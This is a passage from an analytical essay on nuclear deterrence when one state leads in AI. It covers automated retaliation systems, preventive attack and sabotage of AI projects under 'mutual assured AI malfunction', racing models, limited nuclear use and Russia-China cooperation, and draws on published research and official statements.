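| Predelegation | Days or weeks, if commanders hold usable weapons | Weaker political control | Very little | An isolated or disobedient commander fires |
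| Transfer to a duty crew | About 11 years for Perimeter | Bunkers, sensors and command rockets | Rocket tests, but not the rules | An accident during a communications failure looks like an attack |
| Full automation | Unknown; the software would be quicker to write than to test | Testing, on top of the same hardware | Almost nothing | An error that nobody has time to stop |

Predelegation is the only one of these options that a frightened government with land-based missiles could adopt during a crisis, though a crisis is also the worst time to adopt it. China couldn't predelegate quickly if most of its warheads were still in storage. AI might make a system like Perimeter faster to develop than the decade the original took, but a government would still need to build and test sensors and radio links that can survive a nuclear attack.

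The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so during the Cold War the system could reassure Soviet leaders but could hardly have deterred an American attack. Western readers learned of it mainly in 1993, when Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer, described it in the press.

A state that wants deterrence therefore has to announce its system, which gives it a reason to lie, because claiming to have automated retaliation is easy and carries none of the risk of doing it. Nobody could check the claim, because showing the enemy the source code might reveal how to defeat the system. Schwartz and Horowitz think such claims would be most believable from an autocrat who distrusts his army or a government that is losing a war. They add that an enemy doesn't have to be certain the claim is true. If the state leading in AI thinks there is a 10% chance that killing its rival's government would set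 off an automatic launch, that may be enough to deter it.

Bluffing is also dangerous. An AI leader that took the claim seriously would look for ways to disable the system, by jamming its signals or destroying its bunkers and command rockets, which are easier to find than submarines. If the system was real, those attacks could look like the start of the strike it was built to answer. A rival that was bluffing might feel obliged to build the system once the AI leader questioned the claim.

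For a state that fears an attack on its leaders, the least dangerous choices are sealed orders for submarines and a duty crew that can act only after several nuclear explosions. Either could make an enemy less tempted to kill the leaders and give the leaders a reason to wait out a false alarm. Full automation adds protection only against the crew dying or refusing to launch, and a second crew in another bunker would provide most of that protection at far less risk. All of these arrangements make a war harder to end, because an attacker that has killed a government may have nobody left to negotiate with, while commanders who can't reach each other continue to carry out the government's last instructions.

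## Sabotage, preventive attack and first use in a crisis

A rival could act against the AI leader while its own second strike still works, since hiding launchers, building more of them or firing them sooner would not stop the leader from finishing whatever threatens them. It could secretly sabotage the leader's AI development to gain time. It could openly attack the leader's data centres or sensors, which would probably start a war. Or, in a crisis, it could fire a few nuclear weapons early to frighten the leader into stopping. Evidence about sabotage is a poor guide to the chance of open attack or nuclear use, because a government that routinely hacks foreign computers might never consider firing missiles at them.

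### Why a declining state might attack

A state starts a preventive war because it expects to be weaker later. This can make sense if the coming shift in power would harm it more than a war would. But war also harms the rising state, so the two should be able to find a deal that both prefer to war. The political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995 that they may fail because the rising state can't credibly promise to keep the deal once it is stronger.

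Suppose two states share 100 units a year of whatever they value. A war today would leave the rival with 50 a year and the leader with 30, so both would do better with a peaceful split that gave the rival 60 and the leader 40. But suppose that in two years the leader will be able to disarm the rival, unless a war today prevents it. After that, the rival could get only 10 a year by fighting, and the leader would have no reason to leave it much more than that, whatever it had promised. Over ten years, the rival would get about 200 units by waiting and 500 by fighting today.

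Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think preventive war is most plausible when a state can't commit to not dominating others with AI. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, suggests one possible commitment. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI that outperforms people in every strategically important field.) The United States could build its AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments or to create a new AI without that safeguard. Delaney doubts that Washington would accept this restriction. Beijing would also struggle to check what American military computers were running.

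A preventive attack also has to work. Let $q$ be the chance that the leader will gain the capability and use it against the rival, $L$ the harm that would do, $s$ the chance that an attack prevents it, and $C$ the attack's expected cost. Attacking is better than doing nothing if

$$s\,q\,L > C.$$

With $L = 100$ and $q$ at 30%, sabotage with a 10% chance of success is worth 3, which may well exceed the expected loss from carrying it out. A missile attack with a 50% chance of success is worth 15. But if the attack also carries a 25% chance of a nuclear war with a loss of 100, its expected loss is at least 25, so it makes sense only if $q$ is above 50%.

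Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. They also point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think an attack would be especially likely if the other side's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself.

### What the rival would have to know

To estimate $q$, a rival has to predict which weapons the leader's AI will make possible, when they will be ready, and whether the leader would use them. Spies can report on the leader's current models, but Delaney notes that the effects of an unprecedented technology are much harder to predict. He also thinks influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. An American system could therefore surprise Beijing while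 it was working on other designs.

Rendall and colleagues expect officials to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have some experience of it, which may make preventive war less likely for now. RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash ask whether such AI could tempt states into war in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sums up their answer in his newsletter as yes, if people believe in powerful AI (Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*). Informing governments about powerful AI may therefore make them more likely to attack, which puts their advisers in an awkward position.

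The most convincing evidence of a threat to the rival's second strike would probably come late. By the time the leader's attack submarines were repeatedly appearing near the rival's missile submarines, the rival might no longer be able to deter the leader from retaliating against an attack by the rival. The rival can act most safely while its second strike is secure, but it has the least evidence then that it needs to act.

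### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states will disable any foreign AI project that looks likely to give one country control over the rest. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. In their view, the threat of sabotage would deter states from racing for superintelligence. The breakthroughs they worry about include AI that reveals submarines, locates mobile launchers or stops incoming missiles, so fear of losing a second strike is part of the motive for sabotage.

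The sabotage would start quietly. Insiders could corrupt a model's training data, and hackers could make the chips used to train it fail more often. Training is unpredictable even without interference, so the victim might blame bad luck. If this didn't work, the rival could openly attack cooling systems and power plants, then fire missiles at data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary.

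States have sabotaged rivals' nuclear programmes before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's programme, US-Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's and US cyberattacks on North Korea's. But none of those targets could have retaliated with a nuclear strike on the attacker's homeland, and a rival sabotaging an AI leader would be attacking a stronger country. The effects of sabotage can also be temporary. Stuxnet, the computer worm used against Iran, destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, but Iran later installed many more.

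Critics have challenged most steps of the argument, beginning with the motive. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, question whether one state could get far enough ahead to dominate the others, since China and the United States are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a small lead could grow very quickly once AI systems do AI research without people, which they call an intelligence recursion. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman point out that the case for racing already assumes that states understand what superintelligence could do. If that understanding leads the United States to race, it should expect China to understand enough to be afraid.

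**Detection.** A state can only sabotage a project it knows about. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and data centres are poor measures of progress, because a new algorithm can matter as much and leaves little visible evidence. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials said it had surprised them. A state could also overestimate a rival's progress. Washington might see China buying chips for an ordinary cloud service, conclude that China was close to superintelligence and attack. If each side expects the other to make this mistake, each has a reason to attack first.

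Hendrycks and Khoja answer that security at most AI companies is remarkably lax and that intelligence agencies need little reason to spy on them. This is a good reply about American companies, but according to AI Frontiers, Chinese companies are probably much harder to infiltrate, so China may see more of American progress than the United States sees of China's. Spying can also speed up the race, since an agent who can report on a project can often steal from it.

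**Thresholds.** The saboteur also needs to know when to act. The key assumption, according to David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025), is that there is a level of progress rivals can detect and stop in time. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at the intelligence recursion. Abecassis objects that a recursion might take only days or weeks, and Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years.

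Delaney adds that the leader could expand its projects gradually, so that no single step seemed to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja don't think the line has to be precise. The United States has never specified how destructive a cyberattack must be to provoke nuclear retaliation, and no one has tested that threshold by taking down its power grid. But a country knows when it has attacked a grid, while people might disagree about whether an AI company had crossed a research threshold.

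**Dispersed computing.** The dispute over whether AI-related targets can be destroyed is the most relevant to open attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, argues that neither China nor the United States could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues consider the largest data centres easy targets because they are above ground and currently have no protection from hypersonic missiles. Burying one would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

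Both sides could be right, because destroying a few large sites might delay the next model without stopping AI work. Suppose the leader's computing power doubles every year. Destroying half of it would set the leader back one year, and destroying 90% would set it back about 3.3 years. Finished models would survive the attack if there were copies elsewhere. Software used for tracking might also keep working, because it could be small enough to run on ordinary military servers.

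The threat of sabotage deters only if the leading state would rather stop than be sabotaged. Iskander Rehman and two RAND colleagues argue that a state loses about as much by stopping, since its AI project ends either way, so it might as well continue and hope the sabotage fails. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the state would still have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and that ignoring repeated warnings would reveal its intentions. That seems right, but it makes MAIM a way to slow a race and send warnings, which is much less than mutual assured destruction achieved.

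Delaney roughly estimates a 70% chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that it will then delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works. The same numbers imply about a 17% chance that China attacks effectively and the United States refuses to back down, which is the outcome most likely to lead to war. These are one researcher's guesses, but he finds the logic fairly strong and still doesn't expect MAIM to work.

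Under MAIM, states also watch for an intelligence recursion, which is the wrong warning sign for a state worried about its missiles. Software that recognises launchers doesn't require superintelligence and doesn't have to follow anything resembling a recursion. A six-month delay would help only if the rival used the time to protect its forces. Even then, the rival in the earlier example would still be exposed for two and a half years instead of three.

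Sensors may therefore be better targets than data centres. Tracking software is useless without new images and sounds, so a rival could jam the leader's satellites, cut the cables from its seabed microphones or attack its ground stations. The effect would be immediate, but the leader could repair much of the damage. It might also think that a nuclear strike was coming, as it might after any attack on its satellites.

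### The race to deploy first

A rival that can't stop the leader might try to overtake it. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two states racing to build AGI. "Pre-emption" in this model means deploying AGI first, not attacking anyone. The first state to deploy pays a cost $I$. With probability $\pi$ its system works as intended, and it takes a share $1-S$ of a prize $V$ while the other state gets $S$. Otherwise both suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them $D$. The payoffs are

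$$\text{First} = (1-S)\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I,$$

$$\text{Second} = S\pi V - (1-\pi)D.$$

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. Going first is better whenever

$$V > \frac{I}{(1-2S)\pi}.$$

Suppose $I = 1$, $\pi$ is 50%, $D = 100$ and the winner takes everything. Each state will race for any prize above 2, although deploying loses on average unless the prize is above 102. If $D$ is 200 instead, the states still race for any prize above 2, but deploying loses on average unless the prize is above 202. Tan calls the range of prizes over which states race at an expected loss the "suicide region".

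The result depends on the assumption that a state can't reduce the risk of catastrophe by waiting, because its rival will deploy an equally dangerous system anyway. If waiting persuaded the rival to wait too, $D$ would matter again. Tan cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which both states can hold back if the harm from a catastrophe would outweigh the advantage of being first. The states in that model choose before the race starts, while in Tan's model the race is already under way.

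The incentive to go first also depends on how much the loser keeps. If the loser gets 40% of the prize, the threshold rises from 2 to 10, and with an equal split nobody gains by going first. A secure second strike should increase the loser's share, since the winner can't take everything from a country that can still retaliate. An AI leader that left its rivals' nuclear forces alone would therefore give them less reason to race.

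Tan contrasts this with a nuclear first strike, where a state can avoid the catastrophe by waiting. If $\pi$ is now the chance of disarming the enemy, a strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds $(I + (1-\pi)D)/\pi$. With the same values of $I$ and $D$, that threshold is 102 when $\pi$ is 50% but only about 2 when it is 99%. Better counterforce could thus remove nearly all the restraint that fear of retaliation provides. This version also assumes that waiting is safe, which may not be true in a crisis.

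### Reciprocal fear

Two states that both want peace can still go to war if each fears the other will strike first. Thomas Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Suppose a state loses nothing if there is peace, 70 if it strikes first and 100 if it is struck first. If it puts the chance of being attacked at $q$, its expected loss from waiting is $100q$, so it attacks when $q$ is above 70%.

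The AI leader may have a much lower threshold. Suppose it could disarm its rival, so that it would lose 10 by striking first and 80 if struck first. It would then attack if it put the chance of being attacked above 12.5%. If the rival disperses its launchers for safety, the leader's estimate might rise from 5% to 15%. The rival can work this out, and may conclude that it is more than 70% likely to be attacked.

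Most rivals, though, would lose more than 70 even if they struck first. China has too few warheads to aim two at every American silo, and it couldn't count on destroying the American submarines at sea. Russia has enough warheads for the silos but couldn't count on destroying the submarines either. If striking first reduces a rival's losses only from 100 to 95, it should wait until it is 95% sure that an attack is coming.

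A government that fires its whole arsenal before it can be destroyed invites the retaliation it feared, so the phrase "use them or lose them" can be misleading. Losing the weapons would be terrible, but firing them at a country that can still retaliate in full is usually no better. The pressure to use vulnerable weapons makes much more sense if firing a few of them could end a war that has already started.

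### Limited nuclear use

A few nuclear explosions might convince the AI leader that continuing the war was too dangerous, even though they couldn't disarm it. Suppose limited use has a chance $h$ of making the leader stop, with a loss of 20 for the rival, and otherwise leads to a full nuclear war with a loss of 100. The rival's expected loss is then $100 - 80h$. If $h$ is 50%, this is 60, so limited use is better than waiting once the chance of being attacked passes 60%. It is better than an all-out first strike with a loss of 95 whenever $h$ is above about 6%.

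A rival that was losing a conventional war would have even less reason to wait. If defeat alone would mean a loss of 50 and a nuclear attack would bring the total to 100, waiting has an expected loss of $50 + 50q$. With $h$ still at 50%, limited use becomes the better choice once $q$ passes 20%. The numbers are invented, but they support Lieber and Press's expectation that nuclear war would grow out of a conventional one. Limited nuclear use in such a war is more likely than an all-out strike by the weaker side.

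The rival might use a nuclear weapon against a base the leader was using to hunt its submarines, or explode one over empty sea as a warning. Delaney lists tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure as one way to stop American AI. Another is to explode nuclear weapons high above the country, which would damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. He says a few such explosions could set AI back by years. An American test 400 km above the Pacific in 1962 put out street lights in Hawaii, about 1,400 km away, but nobody has tested the effect on a modern power grid or data centre. American officers would see missiles coming towards their country, with no way to know they were meant to explode in space.

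A leader that can disarm its rival has less reason to stop after the rival makes a limited strike. It might expect more explosions and decide to destroy the rival's remaining weapons at once. If $h$ fell to 10%, the rival in the losing war should hold back unless it thought a nuclear attack was more than 84% likely. The rival therefore has a reason to threaten or use nuclear weapons early, before the leader can track them well enough to ignore the threat.

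### What happened in 1963–64 and 1969

Hendrycks and colleagues cite the fact that American leaders considered crippling China's nuclear programme as evidence that leaders will contemplate preventive attack, but the episode also shows how many obstacles such plans face. In July 1963, President Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, find out whether the Soviet Union would act against the programme or accept American action. Nikita Khrushchev wasn't interested. American officials also studied air strikes and sabotage by agents from Taiwan. A State Department study concluded that a Chinese bomb wouldn't change the military balance enough to justify an attack, and that China could rebuild afterwards.

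In September 1964, President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack on China's nuclear programme. China tested its first bomb on 16 October. American intelligence analysts had thought a test unlikely before the end of the year and had expected a plutonium bomb, but China used enriched uranium. The United States had spy satellites and had watched the programme for years, yet an attack based on its best estimates might have missed the most important plant, the one that enriched the uranium.

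Five years later the Soviet Union considered, or pretended to consider, a similar attack. After Chinese and Soviet troops fought over a disputed river island in March 1969, Soviet officials began hinting at strikes on China's nuclear sites. In August, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to such a strike. By October, Chinese leaders had left Beijing and put their armed forces on alert. The Soviet Union didn't attack, and the two governments opened border talks that month. Historians disagree about whether the Soviet Union was bluffing, but the threats seem to have pushed China into negotiating.

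These cases suggest that governments are very reluctant to start a preventive war. China had no nuclear weapons when Johnson's advisers made their decision and only a small, primitive arsenal in 1969, so it was a much safer target than the United States would be. But neither Washington nor Moscow expected to lose its second-strike capability, and each could tolerate a weak Chinese force. A rival that expected an AI leader to disarm it would have far more to lose by waiting.

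States have been less restrained against countries without nuclear weapons. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and both Israel and the United States struck Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. No state has carried out a comparable peacetime attack on a nuclear-armed country. States might be much less reluctant to do so if they were already at war. Delaney notes that attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish if China and the United States were already fighting over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

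### Speed, visibility and the risk of war

The table gives rough judgements, since nobody has tried any of these actions against an AI leader.

| Action | Time needed | Main cost | What the leader can see | Effect on the risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage of AI development | Months or years to gain access | Agents and secret hacking tools, which may work only once | Possibly nothing, or what looks like a technical fault | Small in peacetime, larger if discovered in a crisis |
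| Open attack on data centres | Hours, if suitable missiles exist | Retaliation, probably against the rival's own industry | The attack and usually the attacker | Very large |
| Open attack on sensors | Minutes to days | Loss of the rival's own satellites and sensors in reply | A sudden loss of data | Very large in a crisis, because it looks like preparation for a first strike |
| Limited nuclear use | Minutes to hours, if warheads are ready | Possible destruction of the rival's remaining forces | The explosion, but not whether more will follow | Extreme, since nuclear war has already begun |

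Covert sabotage is the only one of these responses that a rival is at all likely to try in peacetime. It is cheap and deniable, and intelligence agencies already have most of the skills it requires. Russia may have a stronger motive than China, because it has little chance of catching up in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country like Russia might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models.

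How the leader protects its AI projects will affect these choices. Hendrycks and colleagues advise states to leave their data centres vulnerable and build them far from cities, so that rivals can rely on limited sabotage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making the AI industry more resilient. Once in place, resilience would make an attack less rewarding, and governments are unlikely to leave such valuable assets exposed on purpose. But while the leader was still moving its computers underground, a frightened rival would know roughly how long it had left to attack them.

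## Forming a coalition against the AI leader

A rival that can't protect its second strike alone could turn to other states that fear the same AI leader. Russia and China are the obvious partners. Russia has about seven times as many usable warheads, quieter submarines and half a century of experience with missile warning, while China has far more industry and a much stronger AI sector. Partners could help each other in four ways. The times in the table are rough judgements.

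| Contribution | Weakness it addresses | Time needed | What the AI leader could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning data | Too little time to launch before an attack lands | Weeks to link existing radars, years to build new ones | The radars, but not who receives their data |
| Technology | Launchers and submarines that are easy to find | Days for an AI model, about a decade for a quieter submarine | Submarines under construction, but little else |
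| Bases and protected waters | Small or exposed patrol areas | Weeks for a visit, years for regular patrols | Submarines entering and leaving port |
| A pledge to retaliate | Doubt that anyone could reply to a disarming strike | A day to announce, much longer to make believable | The whole pledge, since a secret one deters nobody |

### What partners could share

American missiles fired from the Great Plains at China's western silos would fly over the Arctic and Siberia, so Russian radars could detect them before Chinese ones. A radar 3,000 km closer to the attacker would add about nine minutes of warning. In the earlier example of a 30-minute flight, a Chinese leader who waited for radar confirmation would have between six and 16 minutes to decide, instead of at most seven. Russian data would help much less against missiles from a submarine in the western Pacific, and China would depend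 on Moscow, which could cut off or falsify the data in a crisis.

Partners could also test how well each other's missile launchers are hidden. China could search satellite images for Russian launchers, and Russia could tell China which ones it had correctly identified. Russia would learn which habits gave its crews away, but China would end up with software trained to find Russian missiles, which is a good reason for Moscow to refuse.

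Russia would gain a lot from Chinese AI. In the earlier cost example, the leader needed a 3.6-fold cost advantage to break even. If AI halves production costs every year and Russia is three years behind, the leader gets an eightfold advantage and wins the arms race. Chinese models would cut that advantage to about 1.5-fold, so Russia could keep up. This assumes Russian factories could make full use of the models, which is doubtful. Russia can download China's open models without promising anything in return. Advanced chips would be a bigger favour, but American export controls have left China short of them too.

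China would gain most from Russian submarine technology. In September 2024 Kurt Campbell, then the US deputy secretary of state, said that Russia was helping China with submarines, missiles and stealth in return for Chinese support for its war industry, but he gave few details. Britain's experience shows how much an ally can contribute. The United States agreed to sell Britain Polaris missiles in April 1963, and the first British submarine carrying them went on patrol in June 1968. Five years was fast, but Britain designed its submarines for a missile that already worked, and the two countries had shared nuclear secrets since 1958.

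Chinese submarines could reach more American cities with their missiles from Russian waters. Washington is about 13,600 km from the northern South China Sea but only about 8,700 km from the Sea of Okhotsk, which the Russian navy already protects for its own missile submarines. China's newest submarine missile has a range of roughly 10,000 km. No public evidence shows that Russia has offered China the use of these waters. If it did, an attacker could search for both fleets in one place, and each navy would have to tell its partner's submarines from American ones.

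### Retaliating for one another

Suppose the AI leader has a 70% chance of disarming each of two rivals, independently. Its chance of disarming both is then $0.7^2$, or 49%, so its risk of retaliation rises from 30% against one rival to 51% against both. The risk might be higher, because the leader would have to divide its submarines, missiles and interceptors between two enemies. If that cut its chance against each to 60%, its chance of disarming both would fall to 36%, and its risk of retaliation would rise to 64%.

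Two rivals don't need a treaty to get this benefit, because a country that the leader has just attacked will retaliate on its own behalf if it can. A pledge matters when the leader attacks one rival and spares the other. If the spared rival keeps its promise with probability $b$, the leader's risk of retaliation is

$$1 - 0.7(1-b) = 0.3 + 0.7b.$$

A pledge with a 10% chance of being kept raises the leader's risk in attacking one rival from 30% to only 37%. Once $b$, the chance that the pledge is kept, passes 30%, attacking one rival is riskier than attacking both, which carries a 51% risk. A leader that had decided to strike would then attack both, so a believable pledge makes the partner a target. No pledge can raise the leader's risk above 51% in this example.

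The rivals would struggle to make a pledge to retaliate for each other believable. By the time the spared rival had to keep it, its partner would already have lost its weapons. Retaliating couldn't save the partner and would probably bring destruction on the rival itself. President de Gaulle raised the same problem in 1961, when he asked President Kennedy whether the United States would trade New York for Paris. The United States has tried to reassure its allies by stationing troops on their territory, so that an attack on an ally would also kill Americans. Russia and China don't station troops on each other's territory. China has also promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and it would break that promise if it fired them after the AI leader had disarmed Russia with conventional missiles.

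The independence assumption may also be wrong. Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, again expects AI to track moving targets by combining many sensors, and a leader could use much of the same system in both countries. If $c$ measures how closely the two outcomes are linked, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical), the chance of disarming both is

$$0.49 + 0.21c.$$

This is about 60% at $c = 0.5$. It is 70% at $c = 1$, so the second arsenal adds no protection. The true value of $c$ is probably well below 1, because Russia and China have different launchers, roads, submarines and radio habits.

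A link between the outcomes would also affect how the spared partner responded. At $c = 0.5$, a successful attack on one rival would raise the leader's chance of success against the other from 70% to 85%. Having just seen the leader's method work, the partner might decide that keeping its promise was hopeless, or it might fire at once because it expected to be attacked next.

### What Russia and China have done

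On 3 October 2019, Putin said that Russia was helping China build a missile attack warning system. China-US Focus reports that he also spoke of "an allied relationship", perhaps for the first time. *Russia Aiding China On Missile Early Warning System* (Dahlgren, 2019) noted that the details were unknown. Carnegie Endowment's *How Cozy Is Russia and China's Military Relationship?* (2019) concludes that China apparently didn't buy a complete system, and that Russian help would probably cover radars, satellites and centres for analysing their data. China had begun building its large radars ten years earlier, so Russia may have improved or sped up the work but didn't start it.

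No public evidence shows that the two countries exchange live warning data. They agreed in 2009 to notify each other of ballistic-missile launches, and extended the agreement in 2020. It makes each less likely to mistake the other's tests for an attack, but it doesn't cover American missiles.

China and Russia's joint exercises have moved closer to the skills that a shared defence would need. The two countries held computer-based missile-defence exercises in 2016 and 2017 and a third round on Russian territory in December 2025. In the months before the third round, they held talks on missile defence and strategic stability and practised hunting submarines in the Sea of Japan, according to Business Recorder's *China and Russia hold third joint anti-missile drills on Russian territory* (2025). In August 2025, Russia's Pacific Fleet announced their first joint submarine patrol. Both submarines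 were diesel-electric boats without nuclear ballistic missiles, so the patrol shows that the navies can operate together but not that they would protect each other's missile submarines.

China and Russia have flown joint bomber patrols since 2019. One on 9 December 2025 included a Russian Tu-95, a type of bomber that can carry nuclear cruise missiles (Jiang, 2025, *China-Russia joint air patrol shows ‘resolve to maintain peace, stability’*). The patrols are useful as political signals, but they don't help either country hide its missile launchers or submarines, and bombers at known airfields are among the easiest nuclear forces to destroy.

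China and Russia have described the threat to their second strikes more precisely than their cooperation would suggest. In 2019 they complained only briefly about American missile defences. In their May 2025 statement, they accused unnamed nuclear states of preparing a first strike with conventional or mixed forces, after which missile defences would stop a "radically weakened retaliatory strike". *China, Russia Sharpen ‘Golden Dome’ Missile Defense Critique* (Liang, 2025) compares the two texts and finds the later one much longer and more specific. The 2025 statement describes the same combination of counterforce and missile defence that Western analysts of nuclear primacy have modelled.

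The *Joint Statement by the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2025), published in full by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, also calls for more cooperation on military AI, mainly through an international group of experts on autonomous weapons. That group discusses machines that select and attack targets, not software that finds missiles. The two governments promise to coordinate their approaches to strategic stability, but they do not promise to defend each other. A second declaration from the same visit, *Joint Statement of the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2025), promises larger exercises and regular joint patrols at sea and in the air.

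China and Russia went slightly further in a May 2026 joint statement, translated into English in Friends of Socialist China's *China and Russia agree joint statement on Further Strengthening Comprehensive Strategic Cooperation*. They reaffirmed the 2025 text and said they would "work together to respond" to missiles deployed near them for disarming strikes. They also objected to any country using AI to maintain its hegemony, and Russia welcomed a Chinese plan for a world organisation on AI cooperation. None of this commits either country to share AI that would help the other hide its nuclear weapons, though governments would probably keep such an arrangement secret.

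*No change in course* (Bogusz and Rodkiewicz, 2026) calls the relationship between China and Russia a de facto alliance, but the two governments say it is characterised by "non-alliance" in their *Joint Statement of the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (Xinhua, 2026). Both descriptions are fair. The two governments support each other politically against Washington, but their 2001 friendship treaty, which they extended in May 2026, requires them only to consult if one of them faces a threat of aggression. Russia has been much more explicit with Belarus, which it placed under its nuclear umbrella by name in November 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *Belarus, Russia Practice Nuclear Operations*.

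### Russia and North Korea

Russia has made a firmer promise to North Korea than to China. The treaty Russia and North Korea signed in June 2024 obliges each to give military help if the other is attacked. North Korea sent more than 10,000 soldiers to fight Ukrainian forces in Russia's Kursk region. Both governments publicly confirmed the deployment in April 2025.

The evidence about what Russia gave in return is good for some equipment and poor for the rest. In May 2025, a sanctions-monitoring team set up by 11 governments reported that Russia had supplied air defences and jamming equipment. It also reported that Russia had shared data from North Korean missiles fired at Ukraine, which helped North Korea improve the missiles' guidance. The 11 governments oppose the partnership, but their report is consistent with the weapons seen and recovered in Ukraine. The South Korean press has reported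 that Russia also supplied submarine reactors, but this is much less certain.

Jammers and air defences could help North Korea protect its launchers from drones. Better guidance makes its missiles more accurate but no harder to find. Russia shared valuable technology when it urgently needed shells and soldiers, so a threatened state that has something Russia needs could probably get more help than one that only shares Russia's fears.

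### Why partners hold back

The secrets most useful to a partner would also be the most useful to it if it became an enemy. China would need to know what makes Russian submarines hard to hear in order to design quieter ones, and it could use the same knowledge to find Russia's. Russia already treats this as a danger. In 2020 its security service accused Valery Mitko, an Arctic scientist, of giving China secret material on detecting submarines. He denied it and died under house arrest in 2022. Secrets about nuclear command are even more sensitive, because a partner that knew how launch orders travelled would know how to stop them.

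Moscow has regretted giving China this kind of help before. In 1957 the Soviet Union promised China a sample atomic bomb, but it withdrew the offer in 1959. In 1969 it threatened the nuclear programme it had helped to start. The *Financial Times* has reported on leaked Russian military files from 2008 to 2014 that include an exercise in which Russia used nuclear weapons to stop a Chinese invasion. The files are old, but several of Russia's mobile missile divisions are still in southern Siberia, where Chinese missiles could reach them within minutes.

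Russia would also be the junior partner. Bogusz and Rodkiewicz say that China seems to be drawing out talks on a new gas pipeline to strengthen its bargaining position, and that the May 2026 summit produced no contract for it. If so, Moscow has reason to fear that China would also bargain hard over AI models or chips that Russia's second strike depended on.

Even partners who trusted each other would be tempted to let the other pay. Suppose equipment that jams the leader's tracking satellites costs 10 and is worth 8 to each of two rivals. They should build it because their combined benefit of 16 exceeds the cost, but neither would pay for it alone, and each might wait for the other. China already gets some protection from Russia's arsenal without contributing to it, because American warheads reserved for Russian targets can't also hit Chinese ones. Lieber and Press's 2006 model used more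 warheads against Russia alone than the United States now has deployed.

Neither Russia nor China has shown much willingness to fight for friends. Asia Society reports that both condemned the American seizure of Venezuela's president and the US-Israeli war against Iran, but they didn't go to war over either. This is weak evidence of how one would respond to a nuclear attack on the other, which would threaten its own survival far more directly.

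### Separate deals

The AI leader could also try to split a coalition by offering one member safety. Suppose two rivals that stick together each face a 10% chance of being disarmed over the next decade. If one makes a separate deal, its risk falls to 5% and its partner's rises to 20%. If both make deals, the leader can handle them one at a time, and each faces 15%. Each rival is better off making a deal whatever the other does, although both would be safer if neither did.

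The best reason to refuse is that the leader might not keep its word. Once it had disarmed the first rival, it would need the second rival's goodwill much less. A government that understood this might expect the low risk it was offered to be temporary, and stay with its partner.

China has changed sides before. It fell out with the Soviet Union in the 1960s and began working with the United States in the 1970s. From about 1980, it let the United States use listening equipment in Xinjiang to monitor Soviet missile tests. The two governments had been enemies ten years earlier, but this small coalition worked. They shared sensors and made no promise to retaliate.

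China and Russia now each have their own reasons to talk to Washington. They jointly criticized Golden Dome in May 2026, only days after Xi had met Trump, according to Wang in *China and Russia warn US Golden Dome poses ‘clear threat’ to stability*. At that point Moscow still backed China's refusal to join American-Russian arms talks, according to Reuters' *US ‘Golden Dome’ plan is threat to stability, say China and Russia* (2026).

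On 19 November, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and announced a three-way dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that they set no limits on arsenals. Xi also left out China's usual condition that the other two must first make deep cuts. According to Trump, China has offered to stop building weapons if the United States gives up 2,000, more than half of its usable stockpile. A three-way meeting makes it harder for Washington to bargain secretly with one rival, but an offer like this leaves out Russia, which would have to judge whether China was abandoning it.

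### What the leader's own allies would do

The political scientist Stephen Walt argued in 1987 that states form alliances against the state that threatens them most, which may not be the strongest. If he is right, America's allies would mostly stay with it even if AI made it far stronger, because they fear Russia or China more. The United States had no equal after the Cold War, yet NATO grew from 16 members in 1991 to 32 in 2024, which supports his argument.

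Nuclear primacy could even make American protection more believable. An American president who no longer feared retaliation could defend Estonia without risking New York. In return, allies could offer access to the radars, ports and airfields they host, which the United States would use to track launchers and submarines.

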